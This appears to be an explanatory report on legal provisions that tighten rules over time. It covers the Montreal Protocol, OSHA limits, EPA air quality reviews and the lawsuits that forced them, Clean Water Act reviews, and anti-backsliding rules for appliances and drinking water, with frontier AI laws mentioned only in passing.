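# Legal mechanisms that tighten rules over time, from environmental treaties to frontier AI laws

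## What an escalation mechanism is and how to tell whether one worked

An escalation mechanism is a provision in a law or treaty that sets out how that law's own requirements may, or must, become stricter later. Drafters include one when they expect to learn more about a danger or expect the technology to change. It can be a review every five years, an agency's power to change a number, an expiry date, or a vote that binds every state in a treaty. Environmental and safety law has used such provisions since the 1970s. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) that also contain updating provisions, mostly tied to the amount of computing used to train a model.

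The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, originally required developed countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998–99, according to the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). It also let the parties change that schedule at a later meeting, and they did so twice in five years. *Annex I* (1990), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and UNEP's *Annex I* (1992) brought the deadline forward to 1996.

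Most of the limits that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) places on chemicals in workplace air date from around 1970, and OSHA has since issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances. It acknowledges that many of its limits are outdated and do not protect workers adequately.

The solvent carbon tetrachloride falls under both regimes. The treaty's parties agreed in 1990 to phase it out by 2000 (UNEP's *Annex II*), and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 (UNEP's *Annex II* to the Copenhagen decisions). The federal workplace limit in OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* is still 10 parts per million, a figure from a 1967 standard, while California enforces a limit of 2. The comparison is suggestive but not a clean experiment, because the treaty governs how much of the chemical a country makes and uses, while the workplace limit governs how much a worker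 may breathe. The treaty also ended many uses of the solvent in the 1990s, which presumably reduced some of the pressure to tighten the workplace limit.

### What does not count

Any legislature can pass a stricter law later, and any agency can act under a different statute. In December 2024, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the Toxic Substances Control Act to set a workplace limit of 0.03 parts per million for carbon tetrachloride, as the industrial hygiene association AIHA reported in *EPA Finalizes Exposure Limit for Carbon Tetrachloride, Mandates Worker Protections* (2024). This limit is over 300 times lower than OSHA's, but because a different agency set it under a different law, it is not evidence that OSHA's rule can update itself. The new limit also may not last. EPA (2025) announced that it would reconsider the number, and Borst (2026), in *EPA pushes back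 safety requirements for 2 chemicals*, reported that the agency was delaying the compliance deadlines.

Rules with no working procedure for revision do sometimes tighten, but they tend to do so late. In *Lessons of the Past*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (2016) gives the example of trans fats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared them safe in the 1970s and acted against them only between 2003 and 2013, first with labels and then with a ban. Oye estimates that the delay caused 7,000 to 30,000 extra deaths from heart disease a year.

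A schedule of cuts fixed in advance is not an escalation mechanism, even though its limits get stricter over time. The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. The negotiators settled all of those steps before anyone signed, based on what they knew in 1987. The Protocol's escalation mechanism is a separate paragraph that allows the parties to go beyond the schedule once new evidence arrives.

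### Six parts

Every escalation mechanism has to settle the same six matters, if only by leaving one of them blank.

- What starts it: a date or an event. US air quality standards come up for review every five years, while a plane crash sets off an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, as McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, describe.
- Who supplies the evidence. Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of experts report to the parties before each assessment of the controls.
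- Who decides. For US air quality standards it is the head of the EPA, after outside scientists have vetted the evidence.
- What happens if nobody acts. Some US tax breaks, such as those for building wind and solar plants, lapse on a set date unless Congress renews them, an example from IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of a conference that the International Risk Governance Council held in London.
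- Whether the text prescribes a direction. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1990 to hold a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule".
- Who can compel action. When the EPA fell behind on its air quality reviews, opponents sued and courts ordered it to begin.

The default outcome, meaning what the law provides if nobody acts, can matter more than provisions that sound more ambitious, because busy officials and divided governments do nothing fairly often. In the original Montreal text, the final CFC cut, to 50 per cent, would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Doing nothing therefore produced the stricter rule. At OSHA, doing nothing leaves the figure from 1967 in force.

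The trigger matters too, and there is some direct evidence for this. Every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing regulations, but progress has been slow, according to *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021). For a companion project, summarised in *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Bennear and Wiener searched US law and found at least 20 statutes that call for a review at set intervals, and at least 20 that call for one "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies carried out these reviews inconsistently. In interviews, officials indicated that a review is more likely when a statute specifically requires it and gives a clear interval. Interviews at a handful of agencies cannot establish how large the effect is, but the finding is plausible because a review due "from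 time to time" has no deadline.

People fight over the direction of revisions. A review with no prescribed direction can end in a weaker rule. The obstacles Oye lists include firms' fear that revisions will only tighten rules, and regulators' fear that admitting a rule is open to change will feed demands for deregulation. Requiring revisions to tighten the rule would settle the regulators' worry but confirm the firms'. That may be why drafters so often leave the direction open, though this is a guess about their motives.

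### Stringency and scope

A rule can become stricter by demanding more of those it covers (stringency) or by covering more actors, substances or activities (scope). A revision can tighten one while loosening the other, and a headline number usually reflects only one of them.

OSHA tightened its benzene limit, but not for all of industry. The newer standard allows 1 part per million averaged over an eight-hour shift, but it exempts some segments of industry. OSHA's table still lists the old limit of 10 parts per million because it continues to apply to those segments. Someone who reads only the newer standard would conclude that benzene limits fell by 90 per cent, when they did not change for workers in exempt segments. A legislature could do something similar with AI by adding duties for the largest developers while raising the size at which a developer counts as large. The rules would then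 be stricter but cover fewer developers, with no obvious way to calculate the net effect.

Some legal texts set separate procedures for changing the stringency of rules and changing their scope. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can deepen cuts to a listed substance by a decision that binds all of them, but they added the new controls on carbon tetrachloride through an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A mechanism may therefore tighten existing rules quickly but be slow to extend them, and calling it "strong" would hide that difference.

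### How rare working procedures are

The best-known attempt to count such arrangements is the survey by McCray and colleagues, who looked for what they called planned adaptation. This requires a prior commitment to re-examine an existing policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts in time for the re-examination. Planned adaptation is related to an escalation mechanism but differs from it, because a policy can qualify whether the rule ends up stricter or looser.

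They built their list from what they could find. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush gave all federal agencies 90 days to review their existing rules, and two government lawyers later summarised the agencies' reports. That summary covered nearly 40 agencies and yielded eleven usable candidates. Asking administrative lawyers, agency staff and others produced twelve more. Nine government-wide initiatives, such as presidential orders to review old rules, brought the total to 32.

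The researchers then kept only the initiatives that had actually happened and had involved changes of substance, not just paperwork. More than half of the 32 failed this test. Six of the failures were announced policies of reviewing rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that an agency had carried out any of them. The next screen removed programmes that changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, as well as those that gathered such evidence but didn't use it to change rules. The highway safety agency, for instance, actively studied how its past rules had performed, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule.

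Five programmes survived.

| Programme | What set off a revision | Condition when surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards (EPA) | Five-year review set by Congress | The most developed of the five, though often late |
| Aviation safety | Accidents and near misses | Strong, with an independent investigator |
| Drug safety after approval (FDA) | Reports of side effects | Weak, with little incentive for doctors to report |
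| Human nutrient recommendations | Periodic review by the National Academies | Ad hoc since core funding ended in 1995 |
| Animal nutrient requirements | Periodic review by the National Academies | Only when sponsors can assemble the money |

The air quality programme was the strongest because it reviewed the standards and paid for research aimed at the next review. Over decades, the EPA moved its particle standard from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller particles to illness. The aviation programme worked without scheduled reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and regulators and others have implemented more than 80 per cent of its recommendations across all forms of transport. The old drug programme was weak because it relied on busy doctors to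 suspect medicines they had chosen themselves and then file reports. The nutrition reviews show that a procedure can weaken even if nobody repeals it. In 2008, nine government agencies had to pool their money to pay for a single review of vitamin D and calcium.

Only five of the 32 cases qualified, and the true rate among all rules must be far lower, since every candidate had already been described as a review. The exact figure deserves little weight, though. Oye, one of the three authors, later presented a different sorting of the same 32 cases, in which the outcome was traceable for only 14 and four met the full definition. Those four were air quality, the two nutrition programmes and a review of radiation standards, which was not among the original five. Aviation and drugs were left out. The classification therefore depends a good deal on judgment, but under either count, governments promise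 reviews far more often than they build a procedure that revises anything.

McCray and colleagues noticed that planned adaptation among the five programmes came from outside the agency concerned. Congress designed the air quality reviews and made the accident investigators independent of the aviation regulator. In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. The survey did not systematically compare these programmes with the ones that failed, so it cannot show that either feature caused the success.

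### The yardstick

The survey covered whether a revision procedure existed and functioned, but not whether it tightened any rules. Determining that takes three pieces of information.

One way to tell whether an escalation mechanism worked is to compare what the rule required before and after it was used, in the rule's own units, treating stringency and scope separately. Developed countries had to cut CFCs by 50 per cent by 1998–99 until votes to tighten the rule required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996. The comparison has to be between legal requirements, not pollution levels, because pollution can fall under a rule that never changed.

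Another measure is how often the procedure ran compared with how often it should have run. A review counts as a run even if it leaves the rule unchanged or weakens it. The EPA's air quality reviews have produced both stricter and looser standards, so counting completed reviews would overstate how much they tightened the rules.

The hardest question is what else could explain the change. One possibility is cheaper technology. Oye puts the expected cost of cutting sulphur dioxide at about $550 a ton in 1990 and about $250 in 2005, and a fall like that makes a stricter rule easier to pass with or without an escalation mechanism. Another is new science. McCray and colleagues wondered whether the EPA would have shifted to smaller particles as readily or as fast without the mandatory reviews, and they left the question open.

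Disasters are the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because they often lead governments to create the mechanism as well as to tighten the rules. The Dutch began building continuing review into their flood defences after the flood of 1953, and Japan did the same for its earthquake codes after the Kobe earthquake of 1995. Congress made the US accident investigators independent in 1975, the year after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners. A government is inclined to be strict just after a disaster whether or not it has written a review clause, so early tightening is weak evidence that the clause worked. Tightening that continues ten or twenty years later, when the alarm has faded and different people hold office, is much better evidence.

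## Periodic review that courts can enforce: US air quality standards

The US air quality programme was the strongest of the five that McCray and colleagues found, and it is old enough to show whether rules keep tightening after the initial concern has faded. In 1970, Congress told the EPA to set national limits on common air pollutants, and in 1977 it added a compulsory five-year review. The agency last tightened a limit in 2024. In between, it missed nearly every deadline, often acted only after someone sued, and left the limits unchanged in about half of its reviews.

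### How the review works

The programme covers particles, ozone, lead, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. For each pollutant the EPA first publishes a survey of the science and then sets a primary standard, which caps the concentration in outdoor air. The head of the agency, the Administrator, must choose a level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". (Secondary standards protect crops, buildings and the like, and matter less here.)

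Section 109(d) of the Clean Air Act required the EPA Administrator to "complete a thorough review" of the science and the standards by the end of 1980, and requires another every five years after that. The Administrator must then revise the standards "as may be appropriate", and may also revise them sooner. The EPA had held the power to revise the standards since 1970, but Congress made the reviews mandatory in 1977. The D.C. Circuit, which hears legal challenges to national air rules, called the review an "action-forcing device" that keeps the standards from falling too far behind the evidence in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

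Outside scientists on the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee carry out their own review every five years, and their advice is due about a year before the Administrator's decision. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the committee's seven members must include a physician and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. The Administrator appoints the members and may reject their recommendations, but must then publish the reasons. Anyone who challenges such a rejection in court can cite the written disagreement.

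The EPA Administrator may not consider cost when setting a standard. Industry groups challenged this rule after the EPA issued new ozone and particle standards in 1997, and they lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001). The Court observed that Congress had expressly allowed economic factors in many other parts of the Act, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act*. It concluded that Congress would have been just as explicit here if it had wanted the agency to consider costs. It also rejected the argument that the Act gave the agency so much discretion that it was unconstitutional. States can consider cost and practicality later, when they plan how to meet a standard, and the EPA can do so when it decides how strictly to enforce it.

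Section 109 allows revisions in either direction, but the ban on considering costs favours tightening. An Administrator who wants a looser standard cannot argue that the current one is too expensive, and has to argue that a higher pollution level would still protect health. New research seldom supports that argument. The Supreme Court treated particles and ozone as pollutants that do some harm at any concentration above zero, so larger and better studies tend to find effects at lower levels than earlier ones did.

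If nobody acts, the old standard stays in force, which is a weak default for a mechanism meant to keep up with science. Anyone affected can respond with a citizen suit against the EPA Administrator for failing to perform a duty that the Act makes mandatory, and a missed deadline is easy to prove. The judge can order the EPA to finish its review by a set date but cannot tell it what to decide.

### The standards since 1971

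The EPA lists its decisions in *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* and in matching timelines for ozone, lead and carbon monoxide. The table gives the primary standards, in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) or parts per million (ppm). PM2.5 means particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres.

| Pollutant | First standard | Tightened | Loosened | Left unchanged |
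|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5, yearly average | 15 µg/m³ (1997) | 12 (2013), 9 (2024) | – | 2006, 2020 |
| PM2.5, 24 hours | 65 µg/m³ (1997) | 35 (2006) | – | 2013, 2020, 2024 |
| Ozone | 0.08 ppm over one hour (1971) | 0.08 over eight hours (1997), 0.075 (2008), 0.070 (2015) | 0.12 over one hour (1979) | 1993, 2020 |
| Lead | 1.5 µg/m³ (1978) | 0.15 (2008) | – | 2016 |
| Carbon monoxide | 35 ppm over one hour, 9 ppm over eight (1971) | – | – | 1985, 1994, 2011 |

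The changes vary widely in size. The EPA cut the lead standard by 90 per cent in one step, after leaving it unchanged for thirty years. The yearly limit on fine particles has fallen by 40 per cent since 1997, but the eight-hour ozone limit by only an eighth over a similar period. Carbon monoxide has had the same primary standards since 1971. The EPA also kept its 2010 standards for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide when it last reviewed them, in 2018 and 2019, as the law firm Jenner & Block reported in *NAAQS* (2026).

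The table leaves out the standards for coarser particles, which the EPA set in 1971 and 1987. Each switch to a smaller particle size changed what the agency measured, so the numbers alone don't show how much stricter the standard became.

The tables show 15 reviews of these four pollutants that the EPA completed after the first deadline at the end of 1980, not counting the 2024 particle revision, which it made ahead of schedule. Seven of the 15 lowered at least one primary limit, seven lowered none, and the 1987 particle review changed the unit of measurement. The only clear increase in a limit, for ozone in 1979, came before the first deadline. Since then, the EPA has weakened some standards in minor ways. In 2006, for example, it abolished the yearly standard for coarser particles in the same decision that nearly halved the daily limit for fine ones.

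### Missed deadlines and the suits that followed

Of those 15 reviews, only the 1997 ozone review ended within five years of the previous decision, coming four years after the one in 1993. The 2020 ozone review took about two months more than five years. The rest took from just over six years, for fine particles in 2013, to thirty years, for lead. The latest reviews took about eight years for nitrogen oxides and about nine for sulphur dioxide.

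At least five of the 15 came after a lawsuit. The count is a minimum, since the EPA's tables leave litigation out.

- *Ozone, 1993.* The American Lung Association went to court in 1991, according to *History of Ground-level Ozone Standards*. The EPA then decided against any revision.
- *Particles, 2006.* Environmental groups sued in 2003 over the missed review, and the EPA agreed to a timetable in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, as Legal Planet's *The long slow path to improved air quality standards* (2013) recounts. The daily limit fell and the yearly one did not.
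- *Lead, 2008.* The EPA was acting under a court order when it made the 90 per cent cut, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead* (2010).
- *Carbon monoxide, 2011.* A court set the schedule, and EPA's *Review of National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Carbon Monoxide* (2011) kept the existing standards.
- *Particles, 2013.* A court order and a consent agreement were part of the reason for this revision, which lowered the yearly limit from 15 to 12, the Congressional Research Service noted in *Air Quality*.

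Three of the five suits led to a tighter standard, and the other two led to a decision to change nothing. The lead case is the most persuasive evidence that the procedure itself mattered. The EPA had left the lead standard unchanged for thirty years, under presidents of both parties. Then George W. Bush's administration, which was generally wary of new environmental rules, cut it tenfold on a court's timetable. The court order explains why the cut came in 2008, but its size probably reflects the research that had accumulated over those decades on how small amounts of lead affect children.

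Courts can also review the content of the EPA's decisions. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit found that the EPA had not adequately explained why, in 2006, it kept the yearly particle limit at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, and sent the limit back to the agency for reconsideration. The EPA then lowered it in 2013. The agency can lose such a case if its reasoning doesn't match the evidence it collected, which is one reason the committee's published advice influences its decisions even though the advice isn't binding.

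Faster reviews have not meant stricter standards. In December 2020, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, the EPA completed its ozone review nearly on time and its particle review about three years late. It left every standard unchanged in both.

### The 2024 fine-particle standard

The most recent tightening came from the EPA reopening an earlier decision, not from the five-year deadline. In 2021, a few months after President Biden took office, the agency announced that it would reconsider its December 2020 decision on particles. It added newer studies to its 2019 survey of the science and, in March 2024, lowered the yearly limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³.

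The health test leaves so much room for judgment that two Administrators reached very different conclusions within four years. In 2020 the Administrator took the average pollution level in each of the main US studies and calculated the mean of those averages, which was 13.5. Because this was above the limit of 12, he judged the limit low enough. His successor looked instead for the lowest average level at which a key study had found harm. That was 9.3, in a study published after the earlier review's cut-off, and he set the limit just below it. Both the new evidence and the choice of method contributed to the change. The D.C. Circuit upheld the second approach and said that it was not the only permissible reading of the record.

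The advisory committee also shifted. In the earlier review it split over whether to keep the limit at 12. In the later one all its members wanted a lower limit, with most favouring 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11. Most of the membership had changed between the reviews, which could partly explain the shift, but one of the two people who served both times had backed 12 before deciding that it no longer protected health.

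Industry groups and a coalition of states challenged the new limit, and the court heard arguments in December 2024. The second Trump administration then asked the judges to wait while it reviewed the rule, and at first said it would write a replacement. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike the rule down, which would have returned the limit to 12. As Vargas (2026) points out in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, this would have let the administration avoid the public process that a repeal requires.

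The EPA now sided with its former opponents. It argued that any revision, even an early one, needed the "thorough review" that section 109(d) prescribes for the five-year cycle, and it conceded that the 2022 update was not based on one. It also argued that its predecessors had wrongly ignored costs. On 26 June 2026 the three judges unanimously rejected both arguments. They read "thorough" as applying only to the compulsory reviews, because requiring a full review before every early revision would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science. They also held that the *Whitman* bar on considering costs applies to the decision to reopen a standard as well as the choice of a new limit.

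The ruling protects the 2024 limit, but it also makes early revision easier for an Administrator who wants to loosen a standard. As a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out soon afterward, the EPA now knows that it can reopen a standard early without the full review. It would still have to take public comment, justify a looser number on health grounds alone, and explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

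A lower limit has little practical effect until the EPA officially identifies the areas that exceed it, because that step requires states to draw up plans for cutting pollution. The Act gave the agency until 6 February 2026 to do this, but it missed the deadline, according to Earthjustice's *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*. Health groups and a coalition of states and local governments sued in April. In July a federal court in California gave the EPA until 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

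In late 2026 the limit of 9 is still in force. On 28 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), other business groups and 25 states petitioned the Supreme Court to hear the case and decide whether the EPA may revise a standard early without a thorough review and whether it must consider costs. Jones (2026) reported in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* that the petitions were pending in mid-November. The EPA began consulting states on 2 October about which areas to list, but said it did not think the standard should take effect at all.

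Opponents have also tried to change the review procedure through Congress. A House bill would have delayed the 2015 ozone standard until the mid-2020s and altered the process for future revisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing EPA's 2015 Ozone Air Quality Standards* (2018). A House committee attached a similar delay to the EPA's 2018 budget, but the final law left it out.

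### Workplace limits and wastewater

OSHA's limits on workplace chemicals show what can happen when the law sets no schedule for review. The agency could adopt existing standards without the usual rulemaking during its first two years, and in 1971 it adopted several hundred chemical limits that way. In 1989 it tried to update them together with a single rule that lowered the limits for 212 substances and set limits for 164 that had none. Unions challenged some of the new limits in court as too weak, and industry challenged some as too strict. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court threw out the entire rule. The court held that OSHA had to show for each substance that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the affected industries could feasibly meet the new limit. The agency went back to the 1971 limits and to revising them one substance at a time.

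No statute requires OSHA to revisit those limits by a given date, so a union that wants a stricter one has to persuade a court that the agency's delay is unreasonable. In 1993, a health group and a union petitioned OSHA for a stricter limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. A court ordered the agency to act nearly ten years later, and OSHA set a new limit, about a tenth of the old one, in 2006, thirteen years after the petition.

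Industrial wastewater is the more instructive comparison because the EPA does have a duty to review its rules there. The Clean Water Act requires it to set national discharge limits for each industry, based on what good treatment technology can achieve at an affordable cost, and to revisit them regularly. Yet the EPA did not update the limits for steam power plants between 1982 and 2015. In 2022 the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, reported that about two-thirds of the industry limits were more than thirty years old.

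One reason is that the EPA can satisfy the duty by screening the industries and publishing a plan every two years. It can leave most limits alone without the full public decision that ends an air quality review. Courts have also given it latitude. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled in 2008 that the agency had to carry out its reviews but could largely choose how. Some Clean Water Act standards have no fixed review interval. The statute requires their revision "from time to time", and the D.C. Circuit quoted a 2025 ruling that this wording suggests the EPA has discretion over when to act.

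The air programme therefore has other strengths besides its review deadline. Each review must end in a published decision on a specific number, a committee of outside scientists has already given its view of that number publicly, and the EPA cannot use cost as a reason to keep it. The wastewater programme has deadlines but no comparable committee, and its standards take cost into account. OSHA has no review deadline and must meet a heavy burden of proof for every substance.

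Workload is a serious alternative explanation, though. The EPA has only six air pollutants to review, while its wastewater programme covers dozens of industries and OSHA covers hundreds of chemicals. Even so, the EPA has been late with nearly all six. The same procedure might well fail with several hundred substances, so the comparison supports the air programme's design mainly for short lists.

### Do litigants set the agency's priorities?

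Business groups, notably the Chamber of Commerce, object that deadline suits let whoever files them set the EPA's agenda. If an agency with a fixed staff has to finish one review by a court deadline, it will delay other work, perhaps on more serious dangers. Critics also suspect collusion, which they call "sue and settle". A sympathetic administration can settle with its allies and agree to a tight schedule that binds its successors.

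The 2011 carbon monoxide review gives some support to the first complaint. The EPA spent several years on a court-ordered study of a standard it had already kept twice, then kept it again. No one can know whether the staff would have done anything more useful with the time, but the review was not an obvious priority.

The usual reply is that Congress chose the task and the interval, and a plaintiff only asks a judge to enforce them. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, found that nine of the 32 major rules the EPA had issued over the previous five years followed settlements of deadline suits, and that those settlements set schedules without dictating what the rules would contain. This answers the charge of collusion over content fairly well, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about priorities, because plaintiffs still influence which overdue task the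 agency does first. The comparison with OSHA is a more convincing defence, since OSHA has had far more freedom to set its own priorities and most of its limits are more than fifty years old.

Litigants can also choose not to sue over a missed deadline, a weakness that the critics don't mention. By April 2026 the EPA had missed the five-year deadline for reviewing its standards for five of the six pollutants (ozone, lead, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides), and Jenner & Block found no pending suit to compel any of those reviews. Environmental groups, which usually bring these cases, would rather keep the existing standards than force a review by an Administrator who might weaken them.

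## Rules that forbid weakening, and reviews that permit it

An anti-backsliding rule forbids any revision that makes a standard weaker than the one in force, so a review can only tighten the standard or leave it unchanged. Environmental groups would have less to fear from an overdue air quality review if the EPA were bound by such a rule, but the Clean Air Act has only a partial version. When the EPA relaxes a national air standard, section 172 requires areas that had not met the old standard to keep controls at least as strict as before (Legal Planet, 2025). Federal laws on household appliances and drinking water go further, and the second Trump administration has tried to loosen standards under both.

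### Appliance standards

After the oil embargo of 1973, Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which relied at first on energy-use labels for appliances. In 1978 Congress told the new Department of Energy (DOE) to set binding standards. DOE missed several deadlines and then decided in 1983 that nine products needed no standards. The D.C. Circuit found that decision unsupported, but ten years after the Act no standard was yet in place, according to the history in the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004).

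In 1987 Congress again passed a law, this time based on a compromise between appliance makers and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The statute itself set the first standards, gave the Department of Energy (DOE) dates for reconsidering them, and barred it from amending a standard to raise a product's permitted energy use or lower its minimum efficiency (42 U.S.C. 6295(o)). Manufacturers had reason to accept this restriction, because a firm that has retooled to make efficient models loses money if DOE then lets its rivals keep selling the old ones. De Laski (2025), an efficiency advocate, told a House committee that the clause protects such investments.

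Congress added a general review duty in 2007. Within six years of issuing each final standard, DOE must either propose a stricter one or publish a finding that the standard needs no change. After such a finding, it must review the standard again within three years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) explains. DOE must choose the largest improvement that is technologically feasible and economically justified, so it weighs costs, which the EPA may not do when setting air quality standards.

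These reviews run late too. DOE had missed 17 statutory deadlines by 1997 and 25 by 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). In 2021 DOE reported 33 overdue rulemakings, equal to about half the standards in the programme, including 25 six-year reviews. It later agreed in a consent decree to issue 20 final rules during 2023 and 2024. A ban on weakening does not prevent delay, since the old standard stays in force.

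The ban's first big test involved central air conditioners. Congress had set the minimum for most of them at 10 on the SEER scale, where a higher number means more cooling for the same electricity, and told DOE to decide by January 1994 whether to raise it. DOE missed that deadline by seven years. Its final rule, written under the Clinton administration, appeared in the Federal Register on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush took office. It raised the minimum to 13 and gave manufacturers five years to comply. The new administration postponed the rule's effective date, then suspended it indefinitely, and in May 2002 replaced the 13 with a 12.

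DOE argued that a standard was protected only after its effective date had passed and DOE had finished any reconsideration. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in January 2004, observing that DOE controlled both events and so could have put off the ban for ever. The court held that the ban applies as soon as DOE publishes a final standard, even though manufacturers have years to comply. All new equipment therefore had to meet the minimum of 13 by January 2006, a 30 per cent improvement, according to NRDC's *The Benefits of Reinstating the Clinton Air Conditioner Standard*.

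That result is hard to explain without the ban on weakening. The administration wanted a standard of 12, and the industry's trade association had petitioned for 12, but the final standard was 13. The court also faulted DOE for changing the dates without public comment, but that was an alternative ground. Without the ban, DOE could have held a comment period and then adopted the weaker standard.

Under the ruling, an agency can still avoid locking in a standard by not publishing it. DOE officials signed four final standards in 2016, but the department did not publish them until January 2020, after California and NRDC sued and a federal court ordered it to.

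### The appliance rollbacks of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 DOE announced 47 deregulatory measures, 24 of which concerned energy and water standards. Those 24 comprised 21 proposals, two final rules and one request for information. The proposals would return some products to the level Congress had written into the statute and remove others from the programme. The two final rules have taken effect and ended regulation of the products they covered.

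DOE's main argument is that the ban stops it only from going below the levels Congress set, so it may undo whatever it added later. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) objects that this would let DOE return lighting to requirements that are decades old. *Abraham* is also a serious obstacle, because the Second Circuit struck down the Bush administration's standard of 12 even though it was above the statutory 10.

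DOE has a better case on water. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has said that the statute lets DOE limit water use by showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals, but apparently not by dishwashers and washing machines. DOE also argues that the ban doesn't cover products it added to the programme on its own authority. Consumer and environmental groups have challenged some of the narrower rollbacks, and states have prepared for a larger fight, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

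Opponents have had more success with methods that do not require DOE to amend the standards. The anti-backsliding rule binds the Secretary of Energy but not Congress. In 2025 Congress cancelled three standards that DOE had issued in the last weeks of the Biden administration, for tankless gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a recent rule if the president agrees.

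The courts offer another way around a ban on weakening standards. In November 2025 a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold DOE's 2023 standards for furnaces and commercial water heaters, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules* reported. The Biden administration had defended the standards at the hearing a year earlier, but the Trump administration told the Supreme Court that it considered them flawed. On 8 June 2026 the justices vacated the ruling and told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider in light of the government's new position, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Gas Association v. U.S. Department of Energy*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the order consequential despite its modest form. In *Abraham*, DOE had complained that the Second Circuit's reading would leave an appeal as the only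 remedy for a standard that was too strict. The court replied that Congress had intended this, an answer that assumes the government will defend its own standard.

Two months later, a federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out the standards for stoves and ovens because DOE had bypassed public comment, according to KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*. An anti-backsliding rule does not stop a court from striking down a standard because of a procedural mistake in its adoption.

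Other efforts would make future tightening harder. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) proposed a test under which a new standard would have to cut a product's energy use by 10 per cent, or save at least 2 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years. DOE's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) presents the aim as ending appliance mandates permanently. Manufacturers support the change but told DOE that it should not apply retroactively to finished standards, according to Walton's *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (2026). Their objection to retroactive use fits de Laski's point about protecting investments.

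A threshold may reduce energy savings by less than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service applied an earlier version, 0.3 quadrillion units over 30 years, to the 26 rulemakings that DOE completed between 2013 and 2017. The threshold would have blocked 14 of them, but those 14 accounted for only 8 per cent of the energy saved.

The House went further in February 2026, when it passed a bill that would abolish the six-year review and let the Secretary revoke standards. Senator Mike Lee, who chairs the Senate energy committee, introduced a separate bill in August (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2026, *Chairman Lee Introduces Energy Efficiency Reform Act of 2026*). One advocate said it would make new standards "essentially impossible" to set (Dalban, 2026, *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards*).

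### Drinking water

The Safe Drinking Water Act has had a similar combination since 1996. The EPA must review each limit at least every six years and revise it "as appropriate", and every revision must maintain or increase protection of people's health.

The reviews have changed very little. In the first round, which ended in 2003, the EPA examined 69 regulations and chose to revise one, on coliform bacteria. It finished that revision ten years later. In 2010 it reviewed 71 and chose four, including those for the solvents trichloroethylene and tetrachloroethylene. In January 2017 it reviewed 76 and chose eight, mostly on microbes and disinfection by-products. By the end of 2024 it had not finished revising any of those twelve. The best-known tightening of the period, a cut in the arsenic limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion in 2001, came from a separate order in the 1996 law.

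A rule that forbids weakening, even when combined with regular reviews, can therefore produce almost no tightening over two decades. The words "as appropriate" let the EPA decide that a revision would achieve too little to be worth the effort, and it has reached that conclusion about many contaminants.

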